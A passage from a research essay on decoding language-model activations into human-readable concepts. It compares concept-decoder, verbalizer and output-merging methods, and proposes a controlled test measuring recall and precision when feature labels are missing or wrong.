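*Predictive Concept Decoders* avoids the limit of one description per output. Its encoder compares each activation of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest. The decoder first learns to predict text from these concepts alone, then learns to answer questions. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many purposes.

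A user can therefore read 16 concepts at once instead of sampling descriptions. The study also measures precision and coverage separately. Precision is the average simulator score of 400 randomly chosen concepts. The researchers measure coverage by testing how well the best single concept in the dictionary distinguishes between values of a user attribute, such as marital status.

Both measures improved with more training data but started to level off after about 100 million tokens. Without a correction for unused concepts, nearly a third of all concepts stopped appearing by 72 million tokens, and coverage declined. Adding a loss term to correct this kept more than 90 percent of concepts in use. With enough data, ordinary sparse autoencoders that keep 50 features did better than the 16-concept encoder.

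This coverage score measures whether the dictionary contains a useful concept somewhere, not whether the 16 concepts listed for a particular activation include everything important. A dictionary could score perfectly even if its encoder ranked an important concept seventeenth and so left it off the list. In one test of whether the decoder could detect a disguised harmful request, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the success rate.

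Two case studies suggest that the list can show what individual answers omit. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and earlier research traced this error partly to neurons that respond to dates. The decoder mentioned times or dates in about 30 percent of its answers, but date concepts were among the strongest in more than 90 percent of cases. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, while a legal concept was among the strongest in 48 of 50 cases.

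The second result is weaker because the concept's description also includes full stops, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts. This result shows how label errors return in this method. The encoder learns its concepts without labels, but people can read them only through descriptions that a language model writes from the examples that activate each concept most strongly. For one prompt that implied a male user, the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These descriptions may be accurate for the strongest examples, but they give little idea of what the concepts mean more broadly.

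### Questions and merged outputs

A question can reduce omission by telling the explainer which part of an activation to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by training their verbalizers on LatentQA's questions and answers. All of these verbalizers did better than a model that had not been trained on activations beforehand. However, simpler earlier training, teaching a model to reproduce the preceding text, often worked about as well.

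Simple changes in the wording of a question shifted scores by up to 10 percent in either direction, and the explainers sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. An auditor must also know what to ask. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions written without any question mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought of the right question in advance.

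Another option is to merge several outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Keeping only repeated claims would reduce errors but lose facts that are present at only one token.

Merging the features before asking for a description can also make the description state a relation that the features don't establish. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, their explainer produced "love of coffee". But a passage about a couple in a café could activate both features without anyone loving coffee. The explainer's output is also limited to 15 tokens, far too few to list 80 features.

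### A test with known active sets

None of these studies trained an explainer to list the labels of all active features or compared such lists with merged samples. A controlled test could do both and also measure how well each correction works.

Researchers would start with a few thousand features whose labels have passed strict tests, including tests on weak activations. They would run the autoencoder on ordinary text and record which of these features are active together and how strongly. They would then add up the feature directions at those strengths to make artificial activations whose active features are all known. Keeping only the 2, 8 or 32 strongest features in each would show how the results depend on the number of active features, k.

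They would then train explainers on the same activations with different labels missing. For k = 8 and half the labels missing, the table shows the recall expected from explainers that list several labels at once, if they reach the cross-entropy optimum and don't generalize beyond the labels they have seen.

| Missing labels | Recall of one output | Recall of ten merged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
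| A new random half each time an activation appears | 50% | 99.9% |
| The same half of the dictionary in all activations | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| The weaker half of each active set | 50% | 50% |

For comparison, an explainer trained on one random label at a time would have a recall of 12.5 percent from one output and 74 percent from ten merged outputs. Merging can therefore make up for random omissions but not systematic ones. If an explainer did better than the table predicts on features that never had labels, it would have learned about them from similar features or from its earlier training as a language model.

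As in the secret-word experiment proposed earlier, a second set of explainers would learn from complete label sets in which 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels would either vary or repeat one generic phrase. Researchers could then compare filtering, rewriting and preference training on the same errors. A perfect filter would raise precision from 60 to 100 percent but leave recall at 60 percent, because it would discard the features with wrong labels. To raise recall, a method would have to replace wrong labels with the right ones.

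The test should also record precision after merging outputs. Suppose an explainer gives one label at a time for eight active features, and 40 percent of its outputs are wrong, each in a different way. Only true labels would repeat, so ten outputs would contain about 4.3 different true labels and four false ones. Merging them would lower precision from 60 to 52 percent. Keeping only labels that appear at least twice would remove nearly all the false ones, but recall would fall from 54 to 17 percent.

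All the methods would need the same amount of computation and the same output length limit. Researchers would report recall separately for strong and weak features, since a method could omit every weak feature and still have high average recall.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the test on real activations, using the autoencoder's active features as a partial answer key. Because the autoencoder's dictionary has gaps, a description that matches no active feature may still be correct. The researchers would have to check such descriptions another way, such as by steering the subject model, before counting them as errors.
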